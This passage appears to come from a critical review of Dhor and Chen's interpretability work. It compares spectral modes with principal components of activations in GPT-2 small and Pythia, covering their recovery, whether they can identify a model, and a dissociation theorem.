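The modes clearly carry relevant information, but principal components carry more of it. IOI prompts are all alike in form, which favours principal components.

The selected modes also changed from sample to sample. The subspaces spanned by the top 16 modes had a median agreement of 0.29, where identical subspaces score 1. The recovery theorem helps explain this, because its bound for eigenvectors has an additional factor of κ divided by the smallest gap between eigenvalues, which was about 0.003 in GPT-2 small. As a rough estimate, the theorem's guarantee requires about 10 million examples for eigenvalues and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for eigenvectors.

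Principal components had less of an advantage over the modes when Dhor and Chen used directions from one layer to predict the residual stream in later layers. On a scale where 0 is the best possible prediction and 1 is the prediction from a random subspace, the modes scored 0.48 worse than principal components one layer ahead and 0.12 worse nine layers ahead. The modes never predicted better than principal components.

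### Can the eigenvalues identify a model?

Models that differ only in their random seed can have different eigenvalues. Dhor and Chen proposed calling two models distinct if their eigenvalues differ by more than those from two halves of one model's data. At three depths, this test separated all 36 pairs of models from different families. It also separated all nine pairs of Pythia-160M models that differed only in seed, and the closest of these pairs differed by 4.64 times the threshold.

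The threshold covers only sampling error, but each model also has its own dictionary, and the resulting mismatch does not shrink with more data. The distances still contain some information. A randomly chosen pair of models that differed only in seed was closer than a randomly chosen pair from different families with a probability of 0.84 on an averaged measure of distance, and 0.97 at middle depth. Differences between seeds would give a better threshold, but the test as proposed gives no evidence that the same spectrum recurs across training runs.

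### Must the identifiable and the readable differ?

Dhor and Chen explain the difference between modes and principal components with a dissociation theorem. Principal components are perpendicular. If the eigenvalues of A are all different, each has only one eigenvector direction, so the principal components of the measurements can all be eigenvectors of A only if A's eigenvectors are perpendicular too. In the three models κ was between 38 and 495, so the eigenvectors were not perpendicular, and at least one principal component must differ from every mode.

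The theorem does not give the size of the difference. Dhor and Chen give a two-dimensional family of matrices in which the smaller principal component becomes almost perpendicular to both modes as κ grows, reaching 89.7° when κ is about 500. The difference can therefore be large, but this example does not show that it is large in a language model.

The theorem's conclusion also depends on the construction more than the eigenvalues do. The shear that turned diag(3, 1) into [[3, 2], [0, 1]] in an earlier example kept the eigenvalues but reduced the angle between the eigenvectors from 90° to 45°. A different basis for the same dictionary can make the eigenvectors perpendicular, and the theorem then no longer implies a difference. In their experiments, Dhor and Chen whiten the dictionary, which leaves the measurements with hardly any distinct principal components. The IOI test instead used principal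 components of the original activations. As Dhor and Chen acknowledge, the theorem suggests a mechanism for the result but does not describe that experiment.

They conclude that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object". However, the ablations measure how directions influence behaviour, not whether people can read them, and the theorem does not cover readability. A different dictionary might have modes that are both reproducible and readable.

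The evidence better supports a narrower version of the conclusion, because eigenvalues can recur without their directions recurring. Dhor and Chen also found this when they trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with an extra penalty that pushed the dictionary towards being closed. The difference between eigenvalues from separate samples fell by 41%, but the average best-match similarity between SAE features from different seeds fell too, from 0.526 to 0.428.
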